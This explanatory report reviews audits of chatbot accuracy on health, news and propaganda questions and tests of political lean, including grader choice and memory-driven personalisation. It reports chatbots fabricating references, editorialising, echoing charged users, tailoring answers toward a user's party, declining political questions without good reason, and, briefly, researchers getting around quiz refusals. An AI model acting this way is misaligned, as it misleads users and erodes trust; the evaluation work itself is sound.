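Agnoli and colleagues used a small model called HallOumi to judge whether cited pages supported the summaries' statements. They compared it with human coders on 100 statements, and their figures imply this breakdown:

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: supported | 51 | 16 |
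| Humans: not supported | 3 | 30 |

HallOumi and the humans agreed on 81 statements. The humans marked 67% as supported and HallOumi 54%, so the expected rate of agreement by chance is 0.67 × 0.54 + 0.33 × 0.46 ≈ 0.51. This gives a kappa of (0.81 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.61. By comparison, the two people who checked Grok's verdicts for Xu and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.94.

The table also shows that HallOumi was too strict, because it rejected 16 statements that the humans accepted and did the reverse only three times. A researcher can correct for this. HallOumi recognised 51 of 67 supported statements (76.1%) and wrongly accepted 3 of 33 unsupported ones (9.1%). In the full set of 12,175 statements, it marked 47.1% as supported. If the true share is *s*, then

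0.761*s* + 0.091(1 − *s*) = 0.471,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.567. This matches the corrected figure of 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. Its confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, mainly because people had checked only 100 statements. Running thousands more questions would hardly have narrowed it, but checking a few hundred more statements by hand would have.

Experts also disagree with each other. In another part of the study, GPT-4.1 graded the summaries against criteria written by physicians. On 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded, its agreement with them was 0.707 on a version of the F1 score, compared with 0.681 among the physicians themselves. The grader did about as well as could be expected, but the physicians' agreement is low enough that small differences between systems' scores mean little.

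### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test, conducted with the BBC, of the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked each chatbot the same 30 questions, across 14 languages. The questions were based on what audiences search for, such as "Is climate change getting better?" 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions without knowing which chatbot had written them, plus 353 answers to local questions. They rated an issue "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

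| Type of issue | Answers with a significant issue | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26–67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14–51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8–40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4–24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1–17% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 2–15% |

The 45% figure would have been about 34% without Gemini, which had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The other three chatbots had one in 30% to 37% of theirs. For accuracy alone, the rates for all four were similar, at 18% to 22%. The prompts may have contributed to Gemini's result, since each began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to any of its articles.

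The last two rows of the table measure different faults. A chatbot presents opinion as fact when it drops the name of the person who holds the view. For example, when asked what NATO does, Copilot stated that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, which was a politician's view from a Czech Radio interview. Editorialising means adding a judgement that the source doesn't contain. ChatGPT, for example, called Donald Trump's method of calculating tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The journalists looked for editorialising only in the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned their own broadcaster's work, and found 141 significant cases. The 6% is therefore weak evidence about value judgements in answers based on other sources.

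An answer about climate change shows why missing context needs its own score. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. The source recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. The numbers 25 and 219 both appear in the source, so a checker that only looked for matching numbers would pass ChatGPT's sentence.

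The broadcasters' results ranged from 26% to 67%. Journalists received written and video briefings with examples, and project teams checked every significant issue, but the EBU doesn't report how often two journalists judging the same answer agreed. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the variation comes from language and how much from how strictly journalists judged the answers. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want AI companies to give them more control over their content and better attribution.

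The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The questions had changed, so this is a rough comparison.

The EBU and BBC also published a toolkit with a checklist for a good answer to a news question and a detailed list of errors to look for. A developer could adapt it into the criteria for step 2. The main obstacle is time, since journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

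### Health answers

The study of 250 health answers mentioned near the start tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. The BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead a lay user towards ineffective treatment or harm.

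The researchers designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have made problems look more common than they are in ordinary use. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, and the chatbots did much better on questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Their answers on vaccines and cancer were among the best, while those on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition were the worst. Good results on vaccines are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will answer questions about diet accurately.

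For an audit in mid-September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,610 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, into Google. An AI summary appeared for 96% of the questions. Physicians wrote criteria for each HealthBench question, covering what a good answer should include and which errors it should avoid.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Points earned for accuracy | 54.2% |
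| Points earned for completeness | 21.6% |
| Summaries that passed a general check for false statements | 93.4% |
| Summaries that made a specific error the physicians had warned of | 22.2% |
| Summaries that handled emergencies with the right urgency | 94.9% |

Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and errors for 11%, so the first row does not mean that 46% of the content was false. The criteria also suited longer chatbot answers, which partly explains the low score for completeness.

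The third and fourth rows seem to conflict because they report different checks. In the general check, graders looked for anything factually wrong in a summary. With the specific criteria, they looked for a particular mistake, such as advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the summaries that passed the general check, 28% still contained one of the specified errors. Graders apparently catch more errors when experts list the likely ones in advance.

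Audits of the newest chatbots tend to be small. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* evaluates answers about a type of wrist injury from four chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none was potentially harmful. Four of the eight came from Gemini and four from Copilot. ChatGPT and Perplexity had no errors in 11 answers each. This is weak evidence that they are better, because a chatbot that makes an error in one answer in five would still give 11 answers without an error about 9% of the time.

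Models can still fabricate references when they write them from memory. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. If evaluators counted only fabricated references, a model could score well by citing nothing, just as it can score well on precision by saying little.

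### Experts in 15 countries

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) covers subjects that are harder to mark as right or wrong, such as caste in India and secularism in France. One group of experts wrote a short reference text on each of 30 topics. In 2025, a second group used these texts as background to score answers from the free versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each answer received separate scores from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

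The chatbots generally scored well on neutrality, with country averages from 3.75 to 4.69. Factuality ranged from 3.75 to 4.38. Balance was weaker in several countries, at 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India. The answers usually described laws and institutions correctly but left out the events people argue about. On Romania's health service, for example, they covered low spending and staff shortages but mostly omitted a series of hospital fires and the corruption cases that have damaged public trust.

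The overall score was a simple average of the scores for factuality, balance, neutrality and tone, so half of it depended on neutrality and tone. An answer with 5 for each of those two and 3 for each of the others would get 4, which looks good. Grok had the highest overall average, 4.59, although it had produced more highly problematic answers than expected in the BMJ Group's audit earlier that year. The two tests covered different subjects and used different scoring criteria, so both results could be right.

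### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot's error rate is more informative when you know how people would do without the chatbot. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, made that comparison in July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Each story had one neutral question and one leading question that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" when Russia had bombed it. The researchers put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web search, and to four search engines.

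In an NPR test of how well AI chatbots and search engines spot foreign propaganda, the chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed to challenge it on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). The AI summaries above the search results generally did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered.

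Both standards were lenient. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass, even if most people would never have clicked on it. A chatbot failed completely only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all wrong. Many of the remaining answers were muddled. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers said to have stayed illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph, so anyone who read only the first would have been misled.

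The comparison still favours chatbots, because the search pages did worse even though their test was easier. But all the results come from only 15 false stories, so the size of the gap is uncertain. NPR also checked only the main point of each answer, not every sentence.

### The right number from the wrong state

Some errors pass a careless check because the figure is real. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested this with the income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. These limits differ between states. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of them in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 questions. Each model answered every question twice, without web search.

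| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the limit for pregnancy | 59% | 57% |
| Correct on the limit for infants | 48% | 68% |
| Correct on the limit for parents | 21% | 28% |
| Questions with the same answer both times | 77% | 93% |
| Questions with another state's figure both times | 10 of 153 | 25 of 153 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave New Mexico's income limit for infants as 405% of the federal poverty level, which is New York's limit. A checker that only looks for the number in an official table would mark this as correct. Anyone splitting an answer into separate claims therefore has to keep the place, date and definition in each one, so that the checker tests "New Mexico's limit for infants was 405% in July 2025" and not just "the limit is 405%".

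The number of errors attributed to another state's figure depends heavily on what the checker knows about the state in question. If every wrong answer that matched another state's figure counted, the totals would be 37 for Claude and 47 for GPT. But Claude's answer for parents in Oklahoma, 41%, was both Iowa's current limit and Oklahoma's own limit in 2018, so it may have been out of date. Feng fixed the scoring rules before collecting the reported data and ruled out each state's own figures back to 2018 before attributing an error to another state. This reduced the totals to 10 and 25. Some of these could still be coincidences, because many states share the same limit.

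Repeating a question helps separate stable errors from random ones, but a stable answer isn't necessarily right. GPT-5.6 Sol was the more consistent model, but it also gave another state's figure more often. Both models ran with little or no reasoning, so people using the full chatbots with web search may well get better answers.

### Why the figures differ

The share of answers that fail an accuracy check can depend more on how strict the standard is than on which chatbot is tested. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% of the same answers failed when bias and the choice of sources also counted.

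| Audit | Systems tested | Questions | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Group | Five chatbots, February 2025 | Health, written to strain the models | 50% of answers problematic |
| EBU | Four free chatbots, May–June 2025 | Common news searches | 45% of answers with a significant issue |
| Xu and colleagues | Google's AI summaries, March–April 2026 | Trending searches, half about sport | 11% of claims unsupported |
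| NPR | Six chatbots with web search, July 2026 | False stories from state propaganda | 7% of answers failed completely |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google's AI summaries, September 2026 | Long health questions | 43% of cited statements unsupported |

Some of the figures are per answer and others are per claim, and a low error rate per claim can mean a high error rate per answer. Xu and colleagues' summaries contained about 13 claims each. If 11% of claims are unsupported and the errors fall at random, a summary has a 78% chance (1 − 0.89¹³) of containing at least one unsupported claim. Errors probably cluster in bad summaries, so the real share of summaries with an error would be lower.

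Studies by Xu and colleagues and by Agnoli and colleagues examined the same Google product within six months of each other, yet one found 11% unsupported and the other 43%. The health questions were longer and harder, the two groups used different AI graders, and Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the summary cited. Because of these differences, the two figures are not evidence that the product got four times worse over the summer.

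Question choice also matters within a single audit. In the broadcasters' audit, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. NewsGuard also includes prompts that imitate someone trying to spread falsehoods. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That rate is useful to a developer worried about misuse, but it overstates the risk to someone who asks a question in good faith.

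Many audits test the free versions of chatbots because most people use those, though paid versions often run stronger models. None of these audits compares free and paid versions on the same questions, so the size of the gap is unclear. The BBC's two tests suggest that how recent a version is can matter more than whether it is paid. In December 2024 the BBC used paid versions of three of the four chatbots, and the free versions it tested six months later did better.

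Web search gives a model access to recent facts, but also to whatever falsehoods are circulating. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained web search. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that they also became more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news. Reliable coverage appears later, if at all, and models can still repeat falsehoods after it does. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it had published corrections.

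Anyone who repeats an audit a few months later should expect different results. Results can also vary with the user's location, language and subscription, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. A developer can rerun the same questions with the same criteria after every change of model, adding some new questions each time in case the old ones have entered the training data.

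## Testing a system for political lean

A model's explanations can pass every check for accuracy and still lean politically, meaning that they consistently favour one side. One slanted answer about nuclear power isn't enough to establish a lean, so a tester needs many answers and a way to decide where the political middle is. Testers have defined the middle quite differently, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

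### Questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a quiz designed for people. In the Political Compass, for example, people rate how far they agree with statements, such as that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth, and their answers place them on an economic scale and a social one. In February and March 2026, researchers gave statements from Danish candidate tests to models including Gemini, Llama and those behind ChatGPT. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), they concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

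Political quizzes take little effort to run and let researchers compare a model with voters or parties. But lay users rarely ask a chatbot how strongly it agrees with a statement, and developers often train models to avoid such questions. Researchers at Brookings, a US think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found most of these safeguards easy to get around, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. Answers obtained that way may differ from what ordinary users read. A single left–right score can also place a model that is right-wing on taxes and left-wing on gender in the centre. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that tests need several scales.

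Role-play reveals more about a model's political lean than a quiz does. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over free healthcare, with growing pressure to take a side. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its answers varied so much that its true average could be zero. The three AI judges also scored a deliberately balanced answer at about +15, so the real centre of the scale may be well to the left of zero, and the seven models may be closer to it than they appear. The scenarios show which side a model takes when someone forces it to choose, a situation quite different from a person asking for an explanation.

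### One question with five slants

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test closer to ordinary use. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: one neutral, two mildly liberal or conservative, and two emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't at the border. The model may match the user's tone, but its facts and range of views should stay the same.

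GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers for five kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's slant |
| Personal political expression | Stating a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side where several legitimate views exist |
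| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a good reason |

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored at worst 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero, so some of a score near 0.1 may come from the grader's strictness. Most of the bias took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation.

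The total score combines political lean with sycophancy. A model that echoed every angry user, left or right, would score badly without favouring either side. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. That might mean the models lean left, or only that they are more willing to agree with angry liberals than with angry conservatives.

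OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51% are specifically about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.2% of the political responses. If all the bias were in election responses, it would be about 2% of those, which is still low but 200 times the published figure.

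The test leaves out web search, which a model needs to answer questions about anything recent. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced which pages five models found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. Grok drew heavily on the *New York Times* and Claude on Wikipedia. A model with no political lean of its own could still pass on the lean of its sources.

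OpenAI's scores are also getting old. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated on 20 October, refers to the 2025 test but gives no results for newer models.

### Paired prompts from opposite sides

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Each pair makes the same request from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. A pair would fail if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

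| Model | Even-handedness score | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Anthropic considers the top four about equal. The last column matters because Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the score. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and GPT-5 might have scored better with the instructions it has inside ChatGPT.

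The grader also counted refusals and answers that acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model can therefore be even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays, one for each side. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

Newer Claude models score higher for even-handedness. Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. In October it reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That automated news site checked five of Anthropic's pages and found no confidence interval for the new figure, and no mention of the grader or the number of prompt pairs. It also ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and graders from other companies passed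 between 34 and 36 of them. These results are consistent with a score of 99%, but 36 pairs are too few to rule out 90%.

All of these prompts were single requests, mostly about US politics. Asking a plain question and then three follow-ups is different from requesting an essay, and a model that writes equally good essays for both sides may still lean one way when nobody has specified a side.

### What a score of 95% can hide

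A model that scores 95% fails on about 68 of the 1,350 pairs. Let *L* be the number of pairs in which the left-leaning request got the better answer, *R* the number in which the right-leaning one did, and *N* the total. The score is 1 − (*L* + *R*)/*N*, which depends only on the sum of *L* and *R*, so lean has to be measured separately, as (*L* − *R*)/*N*.

| Better answer for the left | Better answer for the right | Score | Net lean to the left |
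|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 34 | 95% | 0% |
| 43 | 25 | 95% | 1.3% |
| 68 | 0 | 95% | 5.0% |

The model in the first row is slightly error-prone, while every failure of the model in the last row favours the left. If each failure were equally likely to favour either side, a split at least as uneven as the middle row's 43 to 25 would occur only about 4% of the time, so even that row would be a reason to look further.

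The failures can also be concentrated in a few topics. Each topic has nine pairs on average, so 68 failures could be every pair on seven topics and a few elsewhere. A model could be lopsided on abortion, guns, immigration and four other subjects and still score 95%, and those may be the subjects people ask about most. Anthropic gave every pair equal weight and acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

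*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found such a pattern. It adapted Anthropic's method to 11 models and used an AI judge to record which side each unequal pair favoured. The judge marked 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as unequal. In those pairs, it rated the answer supporting a policy as better 11.5 times as often as the answer opposing it, and all 11 models leaned the same way. Gender, immigration and climate change had the lowest shares of even-handed pairs, at 60% to 75%.

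Not all of this is clearly a left-wing lean. Supporting "environmental policies" is usually the more left-wing position, but the topics also included "defense operations" and "security measures", where support is more often right-wing. Some positions are also harder to argue against. Few people oppose "medical services", so a weak essay against them may not be evidence of a political lean. The concentration on gender, immigration and climate is harder to explain without such a lean, since all three have many articulate opponents.

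A developer can avoid the problem by publishing *L* and *R* separately for each topic. The grader has already processed both answers, so having it pick the better one adds almost no work.

### When developers grade their own models

OpenAI used a GPT-5 model to grade GPT-5, and Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude. A grader with the same training as the model it grades may have the same blind spots. If both treat a liberal framing as neutral, the grader won't flag it.

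Anthropic checked its results with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Because most pairs pass, graders would often agree by chance. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time, so 92% agreement would correspond to a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only about 0.56. The lower agreement among people isn't necessarily a fault, because a conservative and a liberal may notice different imbalances in the same pair, and a test of political lean should capture that difference.

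In an appendix, Anthropic describes where the two companies' graders disagreed on a sample of 250 prompts. They disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but avoided the task, for example by saying only that the issue is complex. It also passed some pairs in which both sides got help but one got a better argument. Claude marked both kinds of pair as failures. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore partly reflects Claude's stricter standard of even-handedness, though that standard seems closer to what a user would want.

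The choice of grader can affect scores more than the choice of model. When Amayuelas and colleagues had three graders from different developers mark the same pairs, the share marked even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That 11-point gap is wider than the one between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's table. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, although the three graders agreed about which topics were worst and which side was treated better.

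Graders can have a political lean themselves. Khetan and Khetan's judges rated a balanced answer as left of centre, and Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. Such a grader would make other models look more left-wing than they are. A developer who trained a model until this grader rated it neutral would probably make it lean right.

None of this suggests that the companies rigged their tests. Claude ranked two competitors' models above both Claude models, and Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so others could rerun the method. Human panels would also be far too slow to test every version of a model during training. But the developer still chooses the topics, defines bias, and decides whether to publish a bad result. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) call for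 continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public have a say in how AI affects politics. That seems a better remedy than a different grader, because an outside group can keep asking the same questions after a company loses interest in them.

### Asking the public

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed 10,007 people pairs of answers without saying which model had written them. The participants made 180,126 assessments. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate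 School of Business, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

The agreement between the parties is the strongest part of this evidence. The hostile media effect could have explained complaints from Republicans alone, but it would not lead Democrats to find the answers too friendly to their own side.

Perceived slant is an imperfect measure of unfairness. If one party's position fits the evidence better, an accurate answer may look partisan to everyone. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing questions that depend mostly on values, so their result provides little evidence about questions such as how much of global warming people have caused. Readers also can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard of it, so an answer can leave out a whole position and still look balanced.

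When the researchers then added a short instruction to be neutral, the models gave more ambivalent answers, which people rated as less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Since one sentence can reduce the lean, it is partly a matter of default settings, which a company could change quickly.

### Short answers in Washington, long ones in Swedish

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put the researchers' questions to newer models and limited each answer to 30 words, much shorter than in the original test. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It supported abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes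 on the wealthy and single-payer health care. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder, which identifies the two models as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Models marketed to conservatives also leaned left. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. Gab's Arya, which its maker says has "conservative principles", argued for the left 12 times as often as for the right.

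Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, perhaps partly because the *Post* used the programming interface for developers, which lacks the hidden instructions in the companies' own apps. The complaint about the word limit is fair, but the limit doesn't fully explain the results, since Gemini fit two sides into 30 words. Gemini did this even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, a moral question on which many people will see giving two sides as false balance.

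A much larger study in Sweden seems to contradict the *Post*. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from online quizzes that match Swedish voters with parties, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces. Each task had a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, which made 24,717 prompts for each of six models. With the neutral wording, most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 31 for Claude, 11 for DeepSeek and 9 for Grok.

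The researchers scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it) and compared the averages with the parties' positions. The Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as good news, with Grok as the exception. Grok was much more favourable than the other models to requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22 compared with an average of −0.03).

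"Middle ground" may be too generous a description, because the models seem to have partly gone along with whatever the prompt proposed. The list contains proposals from both left and right, so the resulting leanings cancel out. In the study's own example, the neutral wording is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already suggests an answer. No model came out mostly against any proposal. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals have opposing aims.

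The distance from each party is also hard to interpret. The quizzes code a party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never zero. A model that wrote balanced text on every proposal would score 0 on each, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions, and the closest party would be the one with the mildest views. This could explain some of the Social Democrats' apparent closeness, particularly to GPT.

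The Swedish results also show that paired prompts can miss a lean in a model's default texts. When told to argue for a proposal, the models did so in 83% to 93% of cases, and when told to argue against one, they did so in at least 97%. Grok followed both kinds of instruction about as well as the others, so a test of compliance would have found little wrong with it, yet its default texts on migration, crime and gender were well to the right of theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts for all these figures, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its labels against human ones.

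### How the findings can all be true

OpenAI's models have by now received almost every possible verdict.

| Test | Model | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization Research Lab, 2025 | Several OpenAI models | Answer 30 US political questions | Most slanted of all, in the public's view |
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5 | Answer questions with five slants | Little bias, except on charged questions |
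| Anthropic, 2025 | GPT-5 | Help both sides equally | Even-handed on 89% of pairs |
| Schaul, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Answer US questions in 30 words | 80% of answers only left-leaning |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026 | GPT Chat Latest | Write longer texts in Swedish | Mostly balanced on 77 of 107 proposals |

These tests used different models, and a company can change a model's political lean between versions. But results could differ even for the same model if the tests allowed answers of different lengths. In 300 words, a model can present both sides of the electoral college debate and end with a mild preference for a popular vote, which a grader would probably call balanced. In 30 words, the same model may state only the preference. The *Post* would then correctly find a strong lean, while a test of longer answers would correctly find almost none.

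A test's result also depends on the country, because each test defines the centre by local politics. Americans disagree more sharply than Swedes about high taxes and generous public services, so text that counts as left-leaning in the United States can be near the centre in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar writing test in the United States, all models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

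The American evidence points to a moderate left lean in most models' default answers, which shrinks when the model has room or instructions to cover both sides. In the PARETO study of equal approval, liberals likewise rated GPT-5.4's default answers somewhat higher than conservatives did. A developer could test how much answer length matters by asking one model the *Post*'s questions with limits of 30, 100 and 300 words.

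### Different answers for different users

The tests described so far used a model that had no information about the person asking. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of 160 people's ChatGPT accounts. The participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races and took part in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent the same questions through each account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges were not told which setting had produced each answer.

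Asking twice with each setting was necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Ratings differed by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more between an answer with memory and one without than between two answers without memory. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, which would take an answer from the middle of the range to just above 54% of the others.

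The effect is small, but an ordinary audit could not have detected it. If Democrats get slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones, the average across users hardly changes. The average could also hide a few people whose answers changed a lot.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The sources and tone also stayed much the same, so the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasised. This is the kind of framing that lay users are least likely to notice, and they can't compare their answers with their neighbours'.

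The findings are preliminary. The participants had to be willing to install the extension. The researchers also wrote the questions, and people's own questions might produce larger or smaller differences. Switching memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, because the model often still receives their name and rough location. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of memory, and the full effect of personalisation may be greater.

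### Different answers in different languages

Amayuelas and colleagues also tested whether a model takes the same position on a topic across languages, such as Thai and English. They covered all 2,464 combinations of 16 languages, 14 topics and 11 models. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a simple classifier to tell the passages for the position from those against it. They used the classifier to score the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). The average score of the neutral passages is the model's "neutral point" for that topic and language.

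This method needs no outside definition of the centre, because the model supplies both ends of the scale, but it can't detect a model whose two ends have both shifted to the left. The method measures whether a model is consistent across languages, but not which language gets the fairer answer.

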